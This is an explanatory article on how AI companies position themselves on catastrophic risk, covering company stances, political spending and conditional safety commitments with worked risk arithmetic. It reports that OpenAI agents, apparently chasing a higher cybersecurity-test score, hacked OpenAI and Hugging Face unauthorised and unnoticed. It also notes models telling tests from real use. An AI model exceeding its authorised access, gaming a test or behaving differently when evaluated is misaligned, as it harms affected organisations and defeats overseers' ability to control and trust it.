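# Corporate approaches to AI risk management between catastrophist and laissez-faire positions

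## What is a middle position on AI risk?

A middle position on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) is the view that companies should keep building more capable systems while accepting tests, safeguards and limits that tighten as the danger grows. It lies between the catastrophist and laissez-faire positions. Catastrophists think that advanced AI may cause irreversible disaster, and that development should stop or slow sharply until someone has shown it to be safe. Supporters of laissez-faire think that companies should develop AI freely and leave markets, courts and existing law to deal with the harms.

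### Frontier models and what could go wrong

The argument is mostly about frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, uses "general-purpose" for models and systems that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps the number of developers small. Developers train a model on very large amounts of data instead of writing its skills by hand. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of millions or billions of internal connections until the model's outputs improve. This sometimes produces abilities that nobody predicted, so a company finds out much of what its model can do by testing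 it afterwards.

Most of what a frontier model can do is useful or harmless, and many of its harms are familiar in scale, such as a wrong answer or a fraudulent email. Catastrophic risk is the chance of much larger harm, such as mass death, very large economic damage or loss of human control over AI. Three kinds of catastrophic risk come up often.

One risk is weapons misuse. A person with little training who is trying to make a biological weapon might get stuck on the laboratory work and ask a model what went wrong. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out this kind of help. They add that it is hard to tell how much the need for materials and equipment would still hold such a person back.

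The second risk is cyberattack. A criminal group could use a model to search a hospital's software for a flaw and write a program to exploit it. In one competition, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws first, and it is still unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more.

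Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops before December 2025, judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this. An incident the following summer illustrates the worry on a small scale. Swarms of OpenAI's agents worked together to hack OpenAI itself and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, without alerting any human, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*. Nobody had ordered the attack. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI moved to contain them, so the episode falls well short of loss of control, but it does show software pursuing a goal by means its makers had not authorised.

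### Three instructions for Monday morning

The positions are easiest to tell apart by what a company would do under each. Suppose testers at an AI company find, before its newest model goes on sale, that the model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. The managers meet to decide what to do.

A catastrophist would tell an AI company not to release its model or train a stronger successor, and to explain why publicly. The essay *A frontier AI company should shut down* goes further and says a company should close because nobody knows how to make the technology safe. Safety-minded developers usually answer that somebody else would then build the same thing. The essay argues in response that governments could hardly ignore a firm worth hundreds of billions of dollars that declared its own product a threat to human survival.

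Most catastrophists address governments rather than individual firms. An October 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI vastly more capable than humans, so a person could sign the statement without objecting to today's chatbots. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of extinction, wants states to build an "off switch" first, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous projects and verify that none continue. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that this takes years to build and that even people who see no need for a halt yet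 could support having it. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, says in The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* that he counts only a treaty that shuts AI down as success.

Under the laissez-faire position, a company should release a model when it is ready for customers and obey the same laws as any other business. If a buyer uses the model to commit a crime, the state should prosecute the buyer. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argues for this in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. Its advice on the American government's AI plan compares AI with computers, since the law forbids using a computer to hurt somebody but doesn't dictate how to build one. According to Fortune's *Marc Andreessen blasts AI moral panic* (2023), the firm's co-founder wants companies to be free to build AI as fast and aggressively as they wish, but wants the state to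 prevent regulatory capture, in which companies design rules that only wealthy firms can meet. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen* reproduces his claim that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths from car crashes and pandemics.

The laissez-faire position allows more regulation than its opponents suggest. a16z's *A guide to crafting a liability regime* accepts new rules where the evidence shows a gap, as well as better tools for enforcing existing law. It opposes control over development before any harm has happened, partly because it expects founders to build fewer general-purpose tools if they face crippling fines for what strangers do with them. This approach is weakest on irreversible harm. A court can make a company pay for a data breach, but it can't do much for anyone after a pandemic, and the company may not have the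 money to pay damages.

Under the middle position, the managers hold the release, add safeguards against that misuse, test again, and release the model only once the safeguards work. Ideally, they are following a conditional commitment the company has already published, which is a promise of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place before going on". A safety framework is the policy document that contains such promises. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, mostly voluntarily.

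The boundaries between positions are sometimes unclear. Stop the AI Race, a protest group that marched between the San Francisco offices of AI companies in March and July 2026, wants the head of every major AI lab to commit publicly to pausing if every other major lab credibly does the same. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, admires this demand for its economy, and exchange4media's *‘Stop the AI Race’* (2026) calls it a conditional pause rather than a complete halt. Although the group sounds catastrophist, a chief executive could agree to its demand and keep training models until the condition was met.

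### Stated danger and binding commitment

People who sort companies into camps tend to conflate two scales: how dangerous a company says AI could be, and how far it has limited its own future choices. A speech about extinction scores high on the first scale but zero on the second. A written promise to act when a specific condition is met scores higher on the second, though the company may still be free to rewrite it. A promise that outsiders check limits the company more, and a duty that a court can enforce limits it more still.

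In a guide to the opposing camps in the AI debate, carried by The Standard in September 2026, the news agency AFP lists Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude maker Anthropic, as the best representative of the industry's "doomers". It puts OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon in a "cautious middle". AFP's ranking reflects how dangerous each company says AI is, and even on that measure it is open to dispute. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), a critical piece, notes that Amodei explicitly rejects doomerism. But there is also evidence for AFP's view. Evan Hubinger, one of Anthropic's safety leads, wrote that September: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

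Campaigners for a halt believe Anthropic's conduct shows that it is racing to develop AI. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) describes a hunger striker who sat outside the company's headquarters in September 2025 with a chalkboard that read "Stop the Race to General Intelligence!" A year later Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". When Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, critics pointed out that having the option to pause is different from pausing. *Alex Amadori's Shortform* cites a reply from two colleagues titled "Anthropic did not call for a pause" and accuses AI companies of playing both sides.

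Both descriptions can be accurate. By the definitions above, a company that goes on building frontier models does not follow the catastrophist position, whatever its leaders fear. How firmly it stands in the middle depends on the second scale. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that in late November 2026 Amodei said "we may want limits" on AI systems that build their own successors. He did not say where the line should be, so the statement does not yet commit anyone to anything. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing told investors that each new Claude speeds up work on the next. Investors still bought the shares, which rose 17% above the offer price on 19 November. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) suggests that buying them made sense either way, because investors would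 have no use for their money if the world ended.

A company can also describe the danger as low and still make strong safety commitments. The operator of a nuclear power station may think a meltdown extremely unlikely and still run a reactor that shuts itself down when an instrument reaches a fixed reading. An AI company could do the same, and a reader who judged it only by its speeches would misclassify it.

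### Why uncertainty can favour conditions

Experts disagree widely about the size of the risk. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, said in autumn 2026 that there was "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or of the overthrow of the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls that timeline an outlier even among people who share his fears. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on the same technology, has spent years dismissing such warnings as overblown. Bengio and colleagues say this uncertainty leaves policymakers with an "evidence dilemma", and company managers face much the same problem. Acting early risks entrenching measures that do not work, while waiting for proof leaves society exposed.

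A toy calculation shows why a conditional rule can be attractive. In this example, releasing the next model brings 1 unit of benefit, but it also does 100 units of harm if the model is catastrophically dangerous, which has probability *p*. Stopping has an expected value of 0, while building regardless has an expected value of 1 − 100*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 1%. The company could instead test the model and shelve it if the test flags it as dangerous. If the test catches nine in ten dangerous models and wrongly flags one in ten safe ones, the expected value is 0.9(1 − *p*) − 9.9*p*, or 0.9 − 10.8*p*. This is better than building regardless when *p* is above roughly 0.1%, and better than stopping when *p* is below about 8%.

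The numbers are arbitrary, but the width of the band matters. If the only choices were to build or stop, building would be best at a chance of one in 500 and stopping would be best at one in 20, so somebody who could not tell which chance was right would not know what to do. With the test available, the same policy is best in both cases. Its advantage grows if a safeguard can make a flagged model fit for release, because the company then does not have to shelve the model.

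The calculation also shows when the other two positions are better. If the chance is one in 10,000, the losses from false alarms exceed the harm the test prevents, and the laissez-faire instruction is right. If the harm is 1,000 units instead of 100, stopping is better once the chance reaches about 0.9%, and a catastrophist who has extinction in mind would say that 1,000 is still far too low. With the original harm but a test that catches only half of the dangerous models, stopping is better from about 1.8%. The case for the middle position therefore depends heavily on the test and on what the company does with the result. The case also needs three assumptions, all of which are disputed.

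Warning signs help only if a model shows a lesser form of a dangerous ability early enough for the company to prepare, and faster progress leaves less time to do so. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, concluded in November 2026 that development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

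The signs must also be measurable. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in real use. They also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected until after release. Outsiders may also be unable to see the evidence. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic to reach their conclusion about its pace, but Mother Jones reports that the company then redacted the most important evidence, saying competitors could use it.

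Somebody has to act on warnings, and there is some evidence that companies can. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face attack forced the company to pause its own training. But that pause came only after an actual break-in, and competition discourages companies from slowing down. Axios calls the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all slowed down but each does better by continuing, whatever the rest do. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs, including Amodei, asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing development should that become necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. The request suggests they doubt that any one company would slow down alone.

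### Camps that are not on the line

A spectrum from "stop" to "build freely" leaves out people who reject the question behind it. *The Age of AI Anxiety* (Tran, 2025) uses a scheme by the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, which adds skeptics to the accelerationists and "safetyists". The skeptics include the scholars Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology. They think it is transformative in the way electricity was, and that society and government will adapt to it just as slowly.

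Some critics, such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, focus mainly on present harms, including biased hiring software, surveillance and the power of technology companies. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas describe how such critics attacked the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause because it gave speculative dangers more attention than existing harms. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares texts by MIRI and Andreessen with one from the Distributed AI Research Institute, and finds that the institute presents AI neither as a threat to human existence nor as a welcome source of growth. The institute claims the right to refuse a harmful system even when engineers could build it.

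People in these camps often want more legal intervention than a16z does, including bias audits and antitrust cases, but are skeptical of the disasters that safety frameworks address. A company could therefore keep all its promises about biological weapons without meeting any of their demands.

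## Where do the main AI companies stand?

The main AI companies differ more in which restrictions they would accept than in how dangerous they say AI is. By the autumn of 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all publicly supported some form of slowdown, and Microsoft was warning the public about superintelligence. Most of these statements committed the companies to very little.

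The table roughly places each company on the two scales of stated danger and binding commitment, using statements up to the start of December 2026. The placings are judgements, and a close reading of a company's safety framework could move it up or down. The "accord" is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September. It provides for internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The table leaves out the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developers, which fit the scales badly.

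| Company | Danger it describes | Limits it accepts on itself | Attitude to a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Very high | Accord; outside evaluators at work inside the company; support for laws that could block its releases | Wants one, but rejects a halt |
| OpenAI | High | Accord; a promise to admit outside evaluators | Wants one if governments lead |
| Google DeepMind | High | Accord | Its chief executive supports one |
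| Microsoft | High | Draft rules for its own models, for use from 2027 | Wants fast progress within safety limits |
| Amazon | Moderate | Prefers light regulation | Unclear |
| Meta | Moderate | Accord | Thinks an industry-wide one unnecessary |
| xAI | High | Accord | Its chief executive agrees in principle but expects research to continue |
| Nvidia | Low | Accord | Opposes one |

### Anthropic and OpenAI

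Anthropic describes the greatest danger and has accepted the most limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

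Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense at the time because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn more from how current models misbehave, so they could make good use of an extra year or two. But if slowing down only becomes useful once models are nearly capable enough to be dangerous, there isn't much time left to do it.

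In the same essay, Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees, whether or not its rivals did. The evaluators had started work by November. Anthropic has also supported laws that would bind it. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* describes how the company opposed a plan in President Donald Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years. The company also backed SB 53, a California law that requires AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety protocols. By July 2026, Anthropic (2026) thought transparency was not enough and wrote that governments should ultimately be able to "slow or block the deployment" of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophic harm.

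In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) added in November that legislation should set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without much human involvement. He still calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be safe. This commitment is weak because it depends on what Anthropic believes, and he names no test result that would change its mind.

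Amodei's case for building AI at all rests on a "race to the top", in which a careful company pushes its rivals to be more careful too. His main example is recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic is also drawing others into a race to superintelligence, and that the race to the top doesn't justify this if the safety standard at "the top" is still far too low.

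OpenAI's position is less settled. After the Hugging Face attack, Altman said on a podcast that AI development might have to slow down to leave "enough time for society to harden" against new capabilities, Axios reported. In September, he responded to Amodei, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he also promised to admit embedded evaluators. Yet OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had been one of the main funders of a campaign against strict AI regulation. The Standard describes OpenAI as talking about AI's dangers while continuing to accelerate and court the White House.

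### Google, Microsoft and Amazon

AFP's guide in The Standard describes Google, Microsoft and Amazon as long practiced at talking about safety while persuading Washington to keep regulation to a minimum. The guide is most of the available evidence on Amazon, and it describes the company's lobbying better than its view of the danger. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* notes that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's September proposal. His support shows what he thinks the industry should do, but not when Google would hold back one of its own models.

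Microsoft made a much fuller statement on 14 September, when it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. The draft is 37 pages long, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Microsoft expects AI to surpass people at most tasks within a decade, and calls controlling it "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced", as quoted in MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026). Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that AI must remain under human control to be worth pursuing, according to dpa-AFX's *Microsoft Unveils AI Code Of Conduct Amid Growing Safety Concerns* (2026).

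Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI models puts the company's own rules first, then the policies of the business that runs the model, then the instructions of the person using it. A bank could tell its assistant to discuss only mortgages, and a customer could ask it for shorter answers, but neither could remove the ban on helping with chemical weapons. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) explains that models must also respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down, and stay within the scope people have authorised. The ban on offensive hacking allows authorised defensive work, such as looking for flaws in software. Microsoft also forbids its models to claim that they are conscious. Its reason, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, is that training a system to imitate consciousness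 makes it harder to contain and control.

These rules describe how a model should behave and do not require Microsoft to delay a release. Promises of that kind belong in its separate Frontier Governance Framework. The code covers Microsoft's own MAI models, so it does not obviously apply to other developers' models that the company sells. Microsoft had not trained any model on the code by September. It opened the draft to public comment for six weeks and planned to use a revised version from 2027. Among other things, it asked the public how to "continue to accelerate progress" while keeping the necessary safety constraints.

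### Doubters and open-weight developers

Nvidia is the clearest opponent of a slowdown. Its chips run most of the industry's models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has become a leading voice against slowing down and for light regulation, Texas Public Radio reports.

Meta is closer to the middle. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. This view is coherent, since a company can delay a risky model without thinking that competitors with safer ones should wait. But it relies on every company being willing to delay its own risky models, and Amodei complains that commercial competition pushes them not to.

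Elon Musk, who runs xAI, signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and answered Amodei's essay with "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that his reply outlined no specific policy. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding releases would help against criminals who need access to a model, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which began inside OpenAI's own testing.

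Mistral objects that safety rankings misjudge developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The objection has some merit. These developers can't watch every user or withdraw a model after release, so they will lose marks in a ranking that rewards monitoring customers. Outsiders can also inspect an open-weight model for themselves, and a ranking based on company policies may give no credit for that. Even so, the inability to monitor users or withdraw the model would matter a great deal if the model could help someone make a weapon.

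Leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek also release open-weight models. The official reaction in China to Amodei's plan was hostile. Alberto reports that Global Times, a state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". A Chinese company that wanted to slow down would have to do so in that political climate, but a state newspaper's editorial line is poor evidence of what DeepSeek's engineers think about the danger.

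### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. They warned that as AI systems took over more of the work of building AI, progress might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said society might then need to buy time, but competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" that would let the world control the speed of automated AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces the statement.

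The statement does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. Useful tools might include a way to check how much computing power a rival is using for training, since a company has little reason to trust its rivals if it can't tell whether they have slowed down.

The list had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy made by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. A few days later it had 1,324, according to Willison (2026). Besides Amodei, the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence. SmarterX also names Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence lab. Some Microsoft employees also signed, according to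 Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. An employee's signature doesn't bind the employer, and Zhao's fits awkwardly with Zuckerberg's view that the industry doesn't need to slow down. OpenAI believes that "at some point in the future" AI may accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, and it hopes to contribute to work led by the American government, but neither position requires the company to change anything this year.

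### Conditions for slowing down

Companies that favour a slowdown attach conditions to it, most of which concern what other companies and governments do. Anthropic can admit embedded evaluators on its own, but the rest of Amodei's plan requires AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and then requires democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He says some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will require government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree. He also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, so he wants to keep restrictions on exports of advanced chips. OpenAI expects to work alongside other labs and the open-source community.

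A company can keep a safety framework's promise to test its own model for dangerous knowledge of biology, but it can't control whether rivals join a slowdown. If companies make slowing down conditional on their rivals doing the same, one refusal can excuse all the others. Suppose six companies would each slow down only if all the others did, and each has an independent 80% chance of agreeing. The chance that all six agree is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Real companies influence one another, and Altman's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators suggests the true figure could be higher, though it would be zero if any one company were determined to refuse.

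Governments have done little so far to meet the conditions. Alberto reports that Trump rejected the slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline would not limit AI development. He also argues that a coordinated strategy would provide more time without sacrificing "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Anthropic would give up fairly little in a slowdown on those terms, although it may be the only kind that investors and a president would accept.

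### Election spending

The companies' leaders have also put money into politics. Two networks of super PACs (American groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates) opposed each other over AI in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, whose backers include Brockman and Marc Andreessen of a16z, wants light federal regulation, while Public First wants stricter rules. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First side.

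Leading the Future's network spent about $34 million on candidates for Congress up to 20 October, while groups that favour stronger safeguards spent about $39 million, according to CNBC's analysis of federal filings, summarised in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. After the election, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* put Leading the Future's total at $54 million or more and cited Public First's own figure of more than $63 million for its spending. In both counts, supporters of regulation spent more, even though Leading the Future had initially announced commitments of $140 million.

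Much of the money went into one Democratic congressional primary in New York, where Alex Bores, the architect of the state's AI law, was running. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.3 million against him, and an opposing committee spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost with 35% of the vote to the winner's 39%. The networks were more careful after that. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated a few days before the general election that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

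Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won seats in Congress, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. This comparison overstates Leading the Future's success, because it supported many candidates in safe seats. Some of its winners also want regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". But NDTV Profit points out that blocking a law is much easier than passing one, so opponents of regulation need fewer allies in Congress than its supporters do.

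Anthropic's own contributions are separate from these totals. It gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, an advocacy group linked to the super PACs. The group's priorities include opposing federal rules that override state AI laws without setting a strong national standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). Anthropic says the group cannot use the gifts to influence any candidate's election. The gifts may still affect elections indirectly, because they free up the group's other money. CNA's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* reports that Public First Action supports two political action committees.

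Brockman gave Leading the Future $25 million of his own money in 2026. He backed out of giving another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected strongly following the Bores race.

### How far business models explain the stances

A company's products may shape its statements about risk. This is an interpretation, because outsiders can see products and statements but not motives.

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly keep their models' weights private and sell access to them. They can therefore monitor customers, block dangerous ones and withdraw a model that causes problems, so a law requiring these safeguards would cost them less than it would cost Mistral. The difference showed in July, when most large technology companies signed a letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, as The AI Daily Brief reports. Anthropic did not sign. According to Willison, Amodei responded for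 the company three days later. He warned about misuse, called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities) and said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. Such a crackdown would protect Anthropic's sales and might also protect the public.

Nvidia has a reason to oppose a slowdown, since it sells chips to most of the companies that would slow down. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power and sell AI to other businesses. They gain when those businesses trust the products and use them more, so a code of conduct that makes models more obedient without slowing development would suit their interests.

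The pattern has plenty of exceptions. Google also has a large cloud business, yet Hassabis supported Amodei's proposal. Musk endorsed it although xAI had raised $20 billion to expand its infrastructure and AI development. Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block its own releases, an unusual request for a business, although critics suspect that strict rules would hurt its smaller rivals more. Business models also can't explain disagreements within a company. Pachocki signed the letter asking for ways to slow AI down, while his colleague Brockman, who profits from the same products, was paying for a campaign against strict regulation.

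## How does a conditional safety commitment work?

A conditional safety commitment makes a company's next step depend on what tests find in its own model. The company can therefore keep the commitment without waiting for rivals, if it can implement the required safeguard.

Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, sees these commitments as an appealing compromise. People who think AI will soon develop a dangerous ability expect the commitments to lead to serious safeguards, while those who doubt it ever will expect them to require little more than some testing.

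### Origins

Holden Karnofsky helped to invent the format in 2023, when he worked with METR on the idea of a "responsible scaling policy" and encouraged companies to adopt one. Anthropic published the first that September, loosely modelled on the American government's biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous biological materials. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar policies by mid-2024.

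At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. They agreed to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to explain how they would stay below them. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if no safeguard could bring its risk down far enough. The phrase "if-then commitments" spread that year. Karnofsky used it in a series of papers, and *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* notes that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others recommended such commitments in *Science*.

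Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in January 2025 to work on its policy, so he is not a neutral witness. His later account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), is useful partly because it admits mistakes. He had hoped that companies would work hard on safeguards to avoid the embarrassment of missing their own standard, that governments could later require what companies had already tried, and that more people would come to agree about the risks. He writes that a voluntary pause was never a core goal, although he accepts that Anthropic gave many people the impression that it had bound itself to one.

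### From a named risk to a tolerance

The published policies leave out much of the mechanism. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full, using methods from aviation and nuclear power. The example in the next few paragraphs follows that method, but the company and all of its numbers are invented.

The company starts by naming a risk. It is training a model that will be good at programming, and it worries that criminals could use the model to break into computer networks. It can find risks like this in published research, but it should also ask testers to look for dangers without giving them a list (open-ended red-teaming).

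Some risks don't suit a conditional commitment. If an easy fix exists, the company should apply it, as Karnofsky (2024) points out in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. He reserves the format for threats that need difficult safeguards and could do enormous damage, such as those with a substantial likelihood of costing society more than $10 billion. He also asks whether society could adapt in time. A model that helped fraudsters might do less damage than first expected, because banks would improve their fraud detection after the early cases. The invented example uses a harm of $1 billion, which is below his $10 billion figure, but the arithmetic is the same at any size.

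Next, the company models how the harm could happen. Nuclear engineers work forwards from a fault to its possible consequences, and backwards from an accident to its possible causes. The company can do something similar by splitting an attack into steps and asking experts to estimate the probability of each. Suppose they estimate a 40% chance each year that a capable criminal group uses the model to attack a large payments company, a 25% chance that the model turns a failed break-in into a successful one, and a 20% chance that such a break-in causes $1 billion of damage. Multiplying these gives 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.02, so without safeguards the model poses a 2% yearly chance of a billion-dollar harm.

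The company then sets its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, at a 0.1% yearly chance of a billion-dollar harm. It should do this before it sees any test results, because otherwise it could pick a number that its model already meets.

Campos and colleagues think regulators should make this choice, as they do in aviation. America's Federal Aviation Administration limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. No regulator sets such a limit for AI companies, so Campos and colleagues want each company to publish its own, consult the public about it and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

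### Two indicators and a decision

The company cannot measure a 2% risk directly, so it needs pairs of indicators that it can measure. A risk indicator is a sign of danger, such as the share of a set of hacking tasks that the model can solve. A control indicator is a sign of protection, such as the share of criminal misuse that the safeguards block. The capability threshold is the level of the risk indicator at which stronger protection becomes compulsory.

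Experts link test results to real-world risk. They might judge, for example, which hacking tasks a model would have to solve before it raised a criminal group's chance of planting malicious software in a large American company by 10 percentage points. A test built from those tasks has a real-world meaning that an ordinary benchmark score lacks. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, if a model scores 60% on the hacking benchmark Cybench, the developer must reach a given level of protection against theft to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%.

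In the invented example, the experts decide that a model able to solve 60% of the company's hacking tasks would give criminals as much help as the experts had assumed, and so pose the 2% risk. If risk falls in proportion to the share of misuse blocked, safeguards that block a share *b* leave a risk of 2% × (1 − *b*). To reduce this to 0.1%, they must block 95% of misuse. The protection the company needs therefore follows from its risk tolerance and the danger of its model.

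Testing has to begin well before release. Some dangers arise while a company is still developing a model, as OpenAI found when agents in its own tests attacked Hugging Face. A model can also improve between tests, so the company leaves a safety margin and starts preparing its safeguards when the model solves 50% of the tasks.

Suppose the finished model solves 63% of the tasks. Testers find that the safeguards block 90% of misuse, which leaves a 0.2% risk, twice the tolerance, so the company delays release. It adds another filter and tests again. If the safeguards now block 96%, the remaining risk is 0.08% and the company can go ahead. If it can't get to 95%, Campos and colleagues would have it pause development until it can. If the model had solved only 30% of the tasks, the company could have released it without any of these steps.

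A real commitment would need more than one control indicator. A thief who copied the model could undo its training to refuse dangerous requests and run it without the company's filters, so a measure of how much misuse the company blocks means little unless the company also protects the model against theft.

METR's original proposal also let a developer continue despite inadequate safeguards if it believed that other developers posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including pressing hard for regulation. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. Having to alarm the public about its own product might deter a company from using this exception lightly.

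### When the estimates are wrong

The accuracy of the result depends on the experts' guesses. Suppose the model would actually turn failure into success 50% of the time rather than 25%, and half of the successful break-ins, rather than a fifth, would cause $1 billion of damage. The unprotected risk is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%, and the safeguards must block 99% of misuse to keep the risk within the tolerance. If the company releases the model with safeguards that block 95%, believing that to be enough, the remaining risk is 0.5%, five times its stated tolerance.

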